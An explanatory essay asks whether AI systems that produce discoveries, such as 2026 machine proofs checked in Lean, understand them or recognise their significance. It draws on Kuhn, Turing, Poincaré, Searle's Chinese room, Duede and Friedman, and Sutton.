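# Does an AI system understand its discoveries or only generate them?

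## Finding a result, knowing why it holds, and knowing why it matters

Automated discovery is the use of computer programs to find concepts, scientific laws, conjectures or proofs that their users did not supply. Researchers have built such programs since the 1970s, and for about as long people have argued over whether a program that finds something new understands it or only generates it. Sceptics can no longer reply, as they could for most of that time, that the programs have not found very much. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open mathematical problems within a few months of 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI systems can produce discoveries, and the open question is what else, if anything, they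 do when they produce one.

The question is hard partly because the word "discovery" covers four different achievements. The first is producing a result, such as a gas in a jar or a string of symbols that happens to be a proof. The second is checking that the result is correct. The third is understanding why it holds. Philosophers have rival definitions of understanding, but here it means grasping the result well enough to explain it, foresee its consequences and use it in a new setting. The fourth is recognising its significance, which means judging unprompted that the result matters and for what, and letting that judgement guide what to do next. Historically, different people have often done these things years apart, though the textbook story credits one person with doing them all at once.

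### Who discovered oxygen?

In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) used the story of oxygen, which at least three men have a fair claim to have discovered, to ask what a discovery is. Chemists in the early 1770s explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off. The Swedish apothecary Carl Scheele was the first to make a fairly pure sample of oxygen, but he published too late to influence anyone. The English clergyman Joseph Priestley collected the gas from heated red oxide of mercury. In 1774 he took it for nitrous oxide, which he already knew, and in 1775 for ordinary air with less phlogiston than usual. Antoine Lavoisier, who started after Priestley, possibly on a hint from him, reported in 1775 that the gas was air itself, only purer. By 1777 he had concluded that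 it was a distinct substance and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, a conclusion Priestley never accepted.

Priestley had produced the gas and Lavoisier had explained what it was, but the test they used to check their samples had misled them both. The standard test for the "goodness" of air was to mix two volumes of the sample with one volume of nitric oxide, shake the mixture over water, and measure the gas left over. Chemists knew from experience that ordinary air left one volume and that anything else left more. Oxygen also left close to one volume, so both men took it for air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide, and almost nothing remained. The test had worked for every gas chemists had met before, but, as Kuhn points out, relying on it committed them to the belief that no gas could behave as oxygen does.

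Kuhn argues that Lavoisier saw what Priestley could not because he was already looking for whatever combustion takes out of the air. In 1772, before he began working on the new gas, Lavoisier left a sealed note with the French Academy recording his belief that burning bodies absorb some part of the atmosphere. Priestley's experiments later supplied a candidate. Lavoisier had a sense of why such a gas would matter before he understood it, and this helped him to understand it.

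Kuhn concluded that "who discovered oxygen, and when?" has no answer of the kind people want. If holding the gas is enough, then everyone who ever bottled air discovered oxygen. If the discoverer has to know what the gas is, even Lavoisier may not qualify, because he believed until his death that oxygen was a "principle of acidity" which became a gas by uniting with caloric, the supposed matter of heat. Chemists dropped the principle of acidity only after 1810, and caloric lingered until the 1860s, by which time oxygen had long been a standard chemical substance. On Kuhn's account, discovering a new kind of thing involves recognising both *that* something is and *what* it is, which takes time and often can't be credited to a single person. If an AI system had to give a complete and correct account of a finding to count as understanding it, the same standard would disqualify Lavoisier.

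*Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution*, a later reassessment, disputes Kuhn's dating of the crisis in phlogiston theory to the mid-1770s. It finds a general sense of crisis among French chemists only after Lavoisier openly attacked the theory in 1785. This weakens Kuhn's theory of how scientific revolutions start, but the distinction between finding a result and understanding it depends only on the sequence of who had the gas and who said what about it, which the reassessment doesn't dispute.

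Kuhn's other cases show how easily people can miss the significance of a result in plain view. Wilhelm Röntgen found X-rays in 1895 because he noticed a coated screen glowing some distance from his shielded apparatus, when it should not have, and spent seven weeks finding out why. At least one other investigator had seen the same glow earlier but did not discover X-rays. Many European laboratories had similar equipment by then and must have been producing X-rays for some time without knowing it.

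In 1939, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann's chemical analysis of bombarded uranium pointed to barium, lanthanum and cerium, where nuclear physics had led everyone to expect radium, actinium and thorium. They wrote that as chemists they ought to rename the products accordingly, but that as "nuclear chemists" they could not bring themselves to do it. They had split the uranium atom and stated in print what their evidence implied, but they still suspected that a series of strange accidents had deceived them.

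### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The dispute about machines is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In a less often remembered part of the notes, she granted that someone could make up arbitrary laws for a series, set the engine to work on them, and obtain numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining. She regarded this as a kind of amusement and expected little practical use from it. So she accepted that a machine could produce something new, but not that it could anticipate truths for itself.

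Turing (1950) argued against Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had no evidence of machines that could think for themselves, but this did not show that no machine could. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so if any digital machine can originate things, Babbage's engine could have imitated that machine, given enough storage and speed and a suitable program.

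Turing next considered a variant, that a machine can never do anything "really new". He asked who can be certain that his own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of following well-known general principles. This weakens the common complaint that present systems only recombine what people have already written. The complaint may be true, but anyone who makes it needs to explain why human work isn't also recombination.

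The version of the objection that Turing took most seriously is that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines frequently surprised him, mostly because he calculated in a hurry and got his expectations wrong. He expected critics to respond that the surprise comes from a "creative mental act" by the observer and reflects no credit on the machine. He answered that appreciating something as surprising takes as much of a creative mental act whether the surprise comes from a person, a book or a machine. He also thought the objection rested on the false assumption that a mind that has a fact immediately has all its consequences. Since no mind does, working out consequences is a real contribution, even for a machine that only follows its instructions.

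That last point seems right, and the mathematics of 2026 makes it hard to deny. The argument from surprise is weaker. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace* objects that Lovelace wrote about whether the engine could *originate* anything, while Turing answered whether a computer could *surprise* him. Georgescu's *Science Needs Scientists* recounts how in 1953, three years after Turing's paper, Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou used the MANIAC computer at Los Alamos to simulate a chain of masses joined by slightly nonlinear springs. They expected the energy to spread out evenly and stay that way. Instead it spread along the chain, came back, and spread out again. The finding fed into the later discovery of solitons (waves that travel without losing their shape) and into chaos theory. MANIAC produced a surprise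 in Turing's sense, but the four people reading its output did everything that made it a discovery, from having an expectation to seeing that its failure was important.

Near the end of the paper, Turing returned to Lovelace's objection with an analogy that comes closer to what she had denied. He suggested that an idea put into most minds produces, on average, less than one idea in reply, like a neutron entering an atomic pile below critical size. In a few minds, it produces a whole theory of secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas. He asked whether a machine could be made "super-critical", and did not claim to know. His question is about what follows once a machine has a result, so showing that a machine can surprise people does not answer it.

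### Poincaré's sieve

Henri Poincaré had reached a similar conclusion by observing himself do mathematics. "Invention is discernment, choice," he wrote in his 1908 essay *L'Invention Mathématique*. He argued that merely making new combinations of known things does not count as invention, because anyone can do that and the combinations are endless and mostly of no interest. The valuable ones reveal a kinship between facts that people have long known but wrongly believed to be unrelated.

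Poincaré's own example came from his work on a family of functions he called Fuchsian. He was stepping onto an omnibus in Coutances, thinking about other things, when it struck him that the transformations he had used to define these functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt perfectly certain, carried on with a conversation, and verified the idea when he got home. Later, on a walk by the sea, he saw that certain transformations in arithmetic were also those of non-Euclidean geometry. He worked out that there had to be Fuchsian functions other than the ones he knew, and set out to construct them all. He had recognised, without being told, that the second insight mattered, and he changed his plan of work because of it.

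Poincaré distinguished the sense of what is worth pursuing from checking the result. He admitted that his feeling of certainty sometimes deceived him, and that he found out only when he tried to write the proof. He also noticed that nearly all his false ideas would have been elegant if true. A good sense of what is worth pursuing evidently doesn't guarantee being right.

Poincaré thought a machine could not make the choice, because the rules that guide it are so fine that they are "felt rather than formulated", and he could not imagine a sieve that applied them mechanically. Yet he went on to favour a partly mechanical explanation, in which the mind blindly generates combinations below consciousness and a sense of mathematical beauty lets only the harmonious few reach attention. A programmer can build a blind generator followed by a filter, and the builders of early discovery programs tried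 to write the filter down as an interestingness measure, a score the program uses to rank its own concepts for further work. Poincaré's doubt applies more strongly to that approach, which requires someone to state the rules, than to systems that learn their preferences from examples. Experiments would still be needed to test whether the learned preferences are any good.

In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) distinguish between generating ideas, deciding which to pursue, and accepting some as knowledge. They observe that most discussion of AI concerns generating and accepting ideas, although its effect on which ideas scientists pursue may be the deepest and has been studied least. They worry that when AI makes some projects much easier, researchers may drift towards what is easy for the tools and away from what is important, without anyone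 deciding to.

### Language models, agents and formal proofs

Most of the systems now at issue are language models. A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They then train it further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that an automatic checker marks as correct. The model produces answers, computer code or proofs by predicting one token after another. Ting and colleagues call such models "next-token predictors" and leave open whether one could come to grasp what makes a scientific finding important. The label describes the form of the output and the first stage of training, but not what sort of computation the network carries out to predict well.

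An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. Given a goal, the model chooses an action, such as running a program or searching the literature, receives the result as text, and repeats this until it stops. The website Left to Solve, which lists 57,410 open mathematical problems, shows how far agents can go with little human involvement. A user assigns a problem to an agent, which runs on the user's own machine and submits a proof, and a proof checker accepts or rejects it.

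Such a checker needs a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, in which every definition and inference is explicit, so that a computer can go through it line by line. Ordinary mathematical proofs leave gaps for a trained reader to fill, and De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, stress that mathematicians can check them only because they can understand them. By contrast, someone can be sure that a formal proof is correct without having any idea why the theorem is true.

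The Riemann hypothesis is the extreme case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released the proof he made with its model Claude as 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that volunteers established within a day that the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accept the proof. The result is correct, but Torres notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that these checks do not explain the proof.

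Checking the statement matters because a computer can certify a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. When OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026, 42% came with complete Lean certificates, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The chemists' nitric oxide test had the same limitation, because it addressed only the question built into it.

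De Toffoli and Duede call the Riemann result empty because it gives people no insight. This is a reasonable complaint about what mathematicians have gained so far. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who came to understand the ideas in OpenAI's October papers could do all sorts of new things with them. But the lack of human insight is much weaker evidence about the machine. People do not yet understand the proof, since they cannot read its 17 million lines, but this leaves open whether Claude does. Aaronson also mentions the possibility of leaving the work of understanding and applying those papers' ideas to AI models.

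It is even harder to tell from such results whether an AI system knows why they matter, because famous problems are already considered important. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* sorts unsolved problems into tiers of significance based on mathematicians' assessments. An agent that solves one from the top tier has done something important, but people had identified the problem as important before the agent started. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, was famous long before Claude existed. Anyone attempting a proof of that size still has to judge which intermediate results are worth pursuing, but Alpöge, an expert, spent months guiding the work, and the finished code does not show which of those decisions were his.

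## Arguments over whether discovery requires understanding

We cannot tell from a list of results alone whether the systems that produced them understood them. The answer depends on what understanding is, and it affects whether a system deserves credit for a discovery only if discovery requires understanding. People often confuse the question of whether a system understands with the question of whether discovery requires understanding. The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding, but his argument does not limit what programs can discover. Other philosophers argue that AI systems already make discoveries, even if the systems understand very little.

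### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) responded to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had built to answer questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burnt one, and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, even though this isn't stated in the story, because the program had a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understands the story, a view Searle called "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

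Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. He uses the rules to choose which characters to pass out in response to the ones that come in. Unknown to him, the people outside regard the incoming characters as stories and questions and his replies as answers. Eventually the rules are so good, and Searle so quick at following them, that his answers match a native speaker's, even though he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

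The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces this to two premises and a conclusion, which in simpler words are:

1. If strong AI is true, some program would give an understanding of Chinese to anything that ran it.
2. Searle could run any such program and still not understand Chinese.
3. Strong AI is therefore false.

The most common answer, called the systems reply, is that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does. The system includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the store of symbols. Searle responded that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know, for example, which symbol meant "hamburger".

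This response is less decisive than it sounds. David Cole, a critic discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that Searle says very little about the conversation. If the people outside ask in Chinese how tall he is or what he had for breakfast, the answers won't be Searle's, and they won't reflect his memories or opinions. If anyone understands the questions, it isn't Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that nobody does. Cole also argues that he would still understand English even if each of his neurons were conscious and none of them understood it.

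Searle rightly objected that the systems reply begs the question, because its defenders insist that the system understands when all they know is that it gives the right answers. Cole's points show that the Chinese room doesn't prove that the system lacks understanding, but they aren't evidence that it has any.

Searle's Chinese room argument implies only that producing a theorem isn't enough for understanding it. If a clerk did by hand all the arithmetic a language model used to produce a formal proof, she would eventually write out a correct proof of a theorem she had never heard of. She wouldn't understand the theorem, but it would still be new and true. Turing described a similar case in 1948, a "paper machine" consisting of a chess program in plain English that a person could follow without knowing how to play. Searle assumed that the room's answers were perfect, so his argument gives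 no reason to expect AI systems to fail at discovery, and the discoveries of 2026 don't refute it. For formal proofs, his conclusion is hardly controversial, since the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a proof by the form of its symbols alone and nobody supposes that it understands the theorems it certifies.

The hamburger example also transfers badly to mathematics. Some critics suggested putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, so that it could connect the word to actual hamburgers. Searle answered that the cameras would only send more symbols into the room. Mathematicians can't connect their symbols to objects in this way, because nobody has ever seen a zero of the Riemann zeta function (the subject of the Riemann hypothesis). The mathematician's advantage over the clerk seems to consist largely of abilities, such as saying which variations of the theorem would fail or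 noticing where else the method might work. Searle would say that the mathematician also knows what the symbols mean, but it is hard to say what this knowledge adds to those abilities when nobody has encountered the objects.

### Understanding as an ability

Philosophers of science have often been suspicious of the idea of understanding. Carl Hempel, who did much to clarify scientific explanation, dismissed it as a subjective by-product of research. Some physicists tied it to particular methods. Lord Kelvin associated it with making a mechanical model, and Erwin Schrödinger associated it with forming a picture. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks treat models and pictures as tools for understanding, which they define by an ability. They argue that scientists can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can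 recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, someone who understands that gases consist of moving molecules can see, without solving any equations, that heating a sealed tin will raise the pressure inside.

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, applied this theory to machines, partly because it lets an experimenter judge understanding by its results, without inspecting the method behind them. They imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and chemical reaction, and argue that scientists would still want to understand where the predictions came from. Similarly, a computer's discovery of a material that revolutionised batteries wouldn't count as understanding if chemists couldn't use the underlying principles elsewhere. They also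 doubt that rediscovering a known law shows much, because the programmers know what they are looking for and may unknowingly build hints into the code or the data.

They propose two conditions, and regard either as sufficient for saying that a machine has gained scientific understanding:

- The machine can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of a theory without performing exact computations", and it can use these consequences in a new context.
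- The machine "can transfer its understanding to a human expert".

They also propose a Scientific Understanding Test, in the spirit of Turing's test. A teacher, who may be a human or a machine, tries to explain a scientific theory and its characteristic qualitative consequences to a human student. A human referee then tests the student and the teacher independently. The teacher counts as having scientific understanding if the referee can't tell the two apart by the quality of their "non-trivial explanations in various contexts".

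The ban on exact computations is best read as a ban on calculating the particular consequence in question, since a language model does nothing but arithmetic. A physicist's neurons are also busy when she sees that the pressure will rise, but nobody calls this solving the equations. On this reading, the test depends mainly on the requirement of a new context. A model trained on every physics textbook can repeat the qualitative consequences of any standard theory, so experimenters have to find contexts that its training could not have covered.

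The condition about transfer is circular if taken literally, because a machine must already have understanding in order to transfer it. If the condition requires only that the expert end up understanding, a good textbook meets it. The test avoids this problem because the referee also questions the teacher, and a textbook can't answer questions. But comparing the teacher with the student is an odd measure, since a brilliant teacher with a slow student would fail and a mediocre pair might match each other perfectly. Krenn and colleagues admit that the test will sometimes give no clear verdict. They also set aside whether the explanation is true, which seems right, since otherwise Lavoisier would fail for believing in caloric.

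Each condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a machine that meets neither might still understand. But Krenn and colleagues also claim that a machine that truly understands something will be able to explain it to someone else, even if it is far beyond what human experts know. They give little reason for this beyond the hope of better ways for people and computers to interact. Some truths may have no explanation short enough for a human to follow, so a machine that understood one would still fail this test.

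"On Scientific Understanding with Artificial Intelligence" (2022) found no machine that qualified as having scientific understanding, either in the literature or in a survey of dozens of scientists. The closest case it describes is a program that solved an open problem about producing certain quantum states useful for computing. The core of the program's solution was a new interference effect, expressed in a form that people could understand and apply elsewhere. Even if the program had applied the idea elsewhere itself, it would not have met the paper's standard for understanding, because it could not explain the effect in terms of quantum theory. Language models can at least attempt such explanations, so this obstacle no longer rules out machines in general. Experiments are needed to test whether the explanations reflect understanding.

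Searle would not accept passing the test as proof that a machine understands. His Chinese room gives perfect answers by stipulation, so if its rule book covered physics, it could teach a student and satisfy a referee without understanding the subject. Krenn and colleagues can fairly reply that we only ever recognise understanding indirectly, in people as much as in machines.

### Discovery without understanding

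In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman argue that a discoverer doesn't need to understand the discovery. Eamon Duede is also one of the two philosophers who called the Riemann proof an empty triumph. The two views are compatible, since a machine could discover something without giving people any insight into it.

Duede and Friedman begin by distinguishing finding something from discovering it. In 1974, farmers digging a well near Xi'an struck fragments of the Terracotta Army, but most people wouldn't say that they made a scientific discovery. In 2004, palaeontologists who had searched the Canadian Arctic for years found Tiktaalik, a fossil intermediate between fish and four-legged animals, and everyone agrees that this was a scientific discovery. One possible explanation is that the palaeontologists had knowledge or abilities that the farmers lacked.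 Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini holds that a finding counts as a scientific discovery only if it is linked to the finder's competence in the field, and that discoverers also need insight into their own competence. Other philosophers require broad knowledge of the field. On these views, AI systems can't be discoverers if they lack these capacities.

Duede and Friedman offer a counterexample to the claim that discovery requires deep competence, reflection on one's own competence or broad knowledge of the field. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a second-year doctoral student, noticed some "scruff" on the charts of a new radio telescope. It came from one patch of sky and recurred at fixed intervals. She couldn't explain its significance or say whether it conflicted with any astrophysical theory, but she kept collecting data and took it to her supervisor, Antony Hewish. It turned out to be the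 first known pulsar. Duede and Friedman argue that if any of the three were necessary for discovery, Bell Burnell would not have discovered the pulsar, which is absurd. They conclude that none is necessary, even if all are common among human scientists, and that critics of AI have mistaken features of human science for features of science in general.

In place of these capacities, they propose that a discoverer succeeds in either revealing or bridging a gap in knowledge. Bell Burnell revealed a gap, because existing astronomy could not account for her signal. The discoverers of Tiktaalik bridged a gap that biologists already knew about. The farmers did neither, because they hit the fragments by accident and archaeologists did the rest.

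Their main example of an AI discovery is a system that Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in 2024. It worked on online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and have to go into as few bins of fixed capacity as possible. People rely on rules of thumb because they don't know which items will come next. The "first-fit" rule puts each item into the first bin with room for it, and "best-fit" puts it where it will leave the least space. A language model wrote short programs that scored the bins. An ordinary program then used each one to pack a test sequence, discarded those that broke the capacity limit, and rated the rest by how few bins they used. The system stored highly rated programs in a database, then gave the language model samples of them and asked it to improve on them.

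After about a million rounds, the system had a rule that beat both standard ones on average. It starts from the bin that best-fit would choose. If the item has size *s*, and that bin has remaining capacity *r* and score *S*, the rule changes the bin's score to

*S* × *s* − (*r* − *s*)⁴

and then puts the item in whichever bin has the highest score. The subtracted term depends on the space that the item would leave. It is tiny if the item nearly fills the bin, and grows quickly if the item would leave a larger gap, in which case the item is likely to go elsewhere. Duede and Friedman say that the system discovered this rule, although it had no general mathematical competence and no awareness of its own limits. If the system didn't discover the rule, they ask, who did? The human researchers couldn't have got there alone.

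The pulsar example shows that a discoverer need not understand what the discovery is, but not that she can do without any sense that it matters. Bell Burnell had learned what the charts normally looked like, saw that this signal was different, and decided that it deserved more of her time. Duede and Friedman cite this response to explain why she was more than lucky. A defender of competence could reasonably say that she had the competence that counted. She couldn't explain the signal, but she had much of what it takes to recognise significance.

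In the bin-packing work, the researchers chose the problem, wrote the scoring program and decided what counted as better, so the system bridged a gap that people had already identified rather than revealing a new one. Duede and Friedman's account also has trouble excluding ordinary tools. They exclude pocket calculators because calculators only speed up work that people could in principle do, but people could in principle have tried a million scoring rules too.

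Some scientists raised a different objection, that a discoverer needs standing in the scientific community, perhaps as someone whom others trust or who can give reasons when challenged. Duede and Friedman concede that current AI systems usually lack such standing, but see this as a temporary convention. They cite Ignaz Semmelweis, whose finding that hand-washing reduced deaths in maternity wards was a discovery even though his colleagues rejected it.

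They still think the missing capacities are useful. A scientist who can explain why a finding matters helps colleagues decide where to spend their time. If machines make discoveries without being able to explain why they matter, they argue, scientific institutions will need another way to sort those discoveries. AI systems now release hundreds of results at once, so this problem seems at least as pressing as the question of credit.

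### Sutton on recognising value

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), takes almost the opposite view. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a talk in which he argued that a purely generative model can't make discoveries. In his account, discovery requires a system to generate different possibilities, test them, and keep the ones that work (variation, evaluation and selective retention). A purely generative model learns to produce outputs that resemble its examples, and its good outputs usually owe their quality to those examples. When it produces something truly new, it can't evaluate the result, so a valuable novelty goes unrecognised and "flickers away and is lost".

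The history of X-rays supports the premise about loss. By Sutton's standard, the laboratories that produced them unnoticed before Röntgen had variation without evaluation.

But Sutton doesn't require the generator to evaluate its own output. He accepts evaluation by people or by any clear external signal, such as checkmate in a game, a proof checker accepting a proof, code running correctly, or a high reward in a simulated environment. He says that AlphaGo, AlphaFold, AlphaProof and Claude Code, among others, are capable of "true creativity and true discovery". The bin-packing system fits his scheme, with a language model for variation, a scoring program for evaluation and a database for retention. He finds the same pattern in biological evolution, which involves no understanding, so his argument doesn't support the claim that discovery requires it.

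A system that can check whether its results are correct may still be unable to recognise which ones matter. In Go, a move is valuable if it helps to win, so a program that estimates the chance of winning is measuring the move's full value. A proof checker such as Lean tests only whether a proof is valid. It accepts trivial theorems as readily as deep ones, and there are vastly more trivial ones. A generator guided only by Lean would therefore keep every statement it proved, nearly all of them worthless. In practice, people choose a target they know matters, such as a famous conjecture, and the checker determines whether the system has proved it.

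So an external checker is enough for discovery in Sutton's sense if someone else has already recognised what is worth discovering. But in the longer term, he wants a system that manages variation, evaluation and retention by itself over long periods and keeps learning from what it finds. The Decoder notes that nobody yet knows how far such loops can extend beyond programming, games and other tasks with clear tests.

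Sutton's criticism of purely generative models also applies to fewer systems than it once did, because it concerns models that don't evaluate their own output while running. An agent that runs its code, reads the error message and tries again already does some evaluation. A model rewarded for valid proofs may also learn to tell which steps are promising before a checker tests them. This could be an early sense of what is worth pursuing or only a good guess about what the checker will accept, and Sutton's argument doesn't distinguish the two.

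### Must a proof make sense to people?

For most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that made it true. De Toffoli and Duede think this was important to the purpose of proofs. Mathematicians can in principle go through a proof themselves, so they don't have to take anyone's word that the theorem is true. This requires the proof to be intelligible and shareable. A machine-made proof that nobody can understand may be correct, but it doesn't serve this traditional purpose. The magazine's introduction to their article presents this as a new definition of proof, but De Toffoli and Duede suggest only that the large number of machine formalisations might lead mathematicians to rethink what they want from proofs.

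If the dispute is about the word "proof", mathematicians have long had a definition that includes the machine's work. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's version, in which a proof is a sequence of formal statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by a fixed rule. This definition does not require a reader. Nesterov adds that mathematicians liked to boast of the objectivity it gave them, although to his knowledge none ever submitted an article written that way. He compares proofs with computer programs, noting that a neural network that beats grandmasters at chess is still a program even though nobody can say what chess insight it uses.

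Not having to take other people's word for a result is also a weak basis for De Toffoli and Duede's argument. They acknowledge that mathematicians often have to trust one another's results outside their own specialities. And if a proof only has to be checkable in principle, a formal proof qualifies, since each step is simpler than the steps in a journal article, even though there are far too many to check in practice. The reader of such a proof lacks the idea behind it, so the case for intelligible proofs has to rest on the value of ideas.

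The case for understanding is a good one, and mathematicians made it before AI arrived. The geometer William Thurston wrote that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", and not theorems by themselves. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with this remark and illustrates it from Bessis's own career. One of his best theorems, Theorem 0.5, was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and inventing the concepts that would make it easy to express. Two definitions from the same paper mattered more than the theorem, and one was the key to his later proof of a classical conjecture, which made his reputation. Bessis considers his later self, who solved the conjecture, a "social parasite" on the earlier self who wrote the definitions. He complains that mathematicians give the best jobs for proving hard theorems, which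 AI is now taking over, and no credit for definitions.

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that Terence Tao wants mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on digesting proofs, including finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". This distinction is more useful for thinking about machine proofs than asking whether they are really proofs, because the first proof of a theorem is often ugly, whether a person or a machine finds it.

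András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, questions whether human insight should come first. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that mathematics exists to advance public knowledge and understanding, not to give researchers a rewarding journey. He says nobody would accept cancer researchers turning down a cure from AI because they valued the slow process of finding one themselves. He adds that people can study and generalise the techniques in a readable proof produced by an AI model.

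Juhász's argument is a strong reply to anyone who wants to reserve problems for humans. It is weaker against De Toffoli and Duede, who object to the lack of a readable proof. Juhász wrote before the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, and his point about studying and generalising techniques assumes that someone can read the proofs that contain them. The comparison with cancer is also imperfect, because a cure helps patients even if nobody knows how it works, whereas much of the benefit of a theorem in pure mathematics comes from what people learn from it.

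Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, doubts that machine proofs have to stay unreadable. Letovsky, a computer scientist, wrote his doctoral thesis in the 1980s on getting computers to understand programs. His method rewrote a program in terms of familiar patterns, which made it shorter and easier to follow. He suggests doing the same for proofs. A proof that seems to offer no insight may have an equivalent that does, and a proof's length when written using a shared library of known definitions and theorems is a rough guide to how comprehensible it is. If the same pattern of reasoning occurs a thousand times, one new definition can replace every occurrence. Machine proofs may be hard to follow partly because the machine never introduced the definitions that would have shortened them.

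Letovsky's proposal and Bessis's story both point to a lack of good definitions. Length can't be all that matters, since a very short proof can be baffling, and Letovsky accepts that comprehensibility and insight may be different things. But people can try his proposal. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) begins a human-sized account of that proof by dividing the argument into fourteen components.

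These arguments concern whether people understand a proof, which is a separate question from whether the machine does. People came to understand the surprising result of the MANIAC simulation, while the computer understood nothing. A future system might understand a proof that no human ever will. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that lasting human understanding is an indispensable aim of science. An AI system's understanding, however good, would not fulfil that aim, they argue, because people would still be unable to explain, challenge or correct the claims they relied on. Heidari and Mohseni would let society use a result that nobody understands, as doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century, but would record it as verified and not yet understood.

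If De Toffoli and Duede are right, they have a serious complaint about what AI is doing for mathematics, but it isn't evidence about whether the machine understands. A proof that people can't read might come from a system that understands it but was never asked to explain it, or from one that couldn't explain it if asked. Finding out which requires asking for an explanation, which is in effect the teaching test of Krenn and colleagues.

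### Does understanding need conscious experience?

Searle's original 1980 argument was about understanding, but by 2010 he was describing its conclusion as one about consciousness and intentionality (the property of being about something, as a thought can be about Manhattan). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support this change. Someone who rejects the link between understanding and consciousness could hold that a program understands language without being conscious, or that a robot is as conscious as a dog but understands no language.

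The link between understanding and conscious experience has some intuitive force. When Searle compares reading English with shuffling Chinese characters, part of the difference he notices is in how they feel. Leibniz made a related point about three centuries ago. He imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, where a visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would also see only parts at work, and brains do understand things. Poincaré's experience is another reason for caution. He believed that much of his mathematical work went on below consciousness. If he was right, conscious experience accompanied the result more than the work of finding it.

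In *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022) reach a sceptical conclusion more cautiously than Searle does. They argue that there is no need to attribute understanding to AI systems, because everything these systems do can be explained as mechanical processing of signs. But an explanation of a system's parts doesn't automatically compete with an explanation in terms of what the whole system understands. Neuroscientists may one day explain everything a mathematician does in terms of neurons, but this wouldn't show that the mathematician understood nothing.

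If understanding does require conscious experience, no achievement in science can establish that a machine has it. Searle said as much when critics asked how he knew that other people understood anything. He replied that the issue was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know it. He did think we could investigate whether something other than a brain could have the physical powers that produce understanding, and compared this to asking whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll. But chemists can measure what photosynthesis produces, while nobody has a comparable measurement of conscious understanding that doesn't rely on behaviour or self-reports. Searle's argument rules out both as evidence for a machine known to be running a program. Progress would have to come from a theory of which physical processes produce experience, and an AI system's proofs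 and predictions would have no bearing on that theory.

If understanding consists of abilities, researchers can test for it with the tools they already have. They can change an assumption in a theorem and ask the system what no longer holds, before it can calculate the answer. They can also ask it to apply a method in a field where nobody has used it, or to teach an expert who must then solve a new problem. A system can fail any of these tests, and the results may well differ between subjects. The same system might understand a great deal of algebra and very little chemistry. The main rival explanation for a success is that the system remembered something from its training, and experimenters can make this less likely by using new material.

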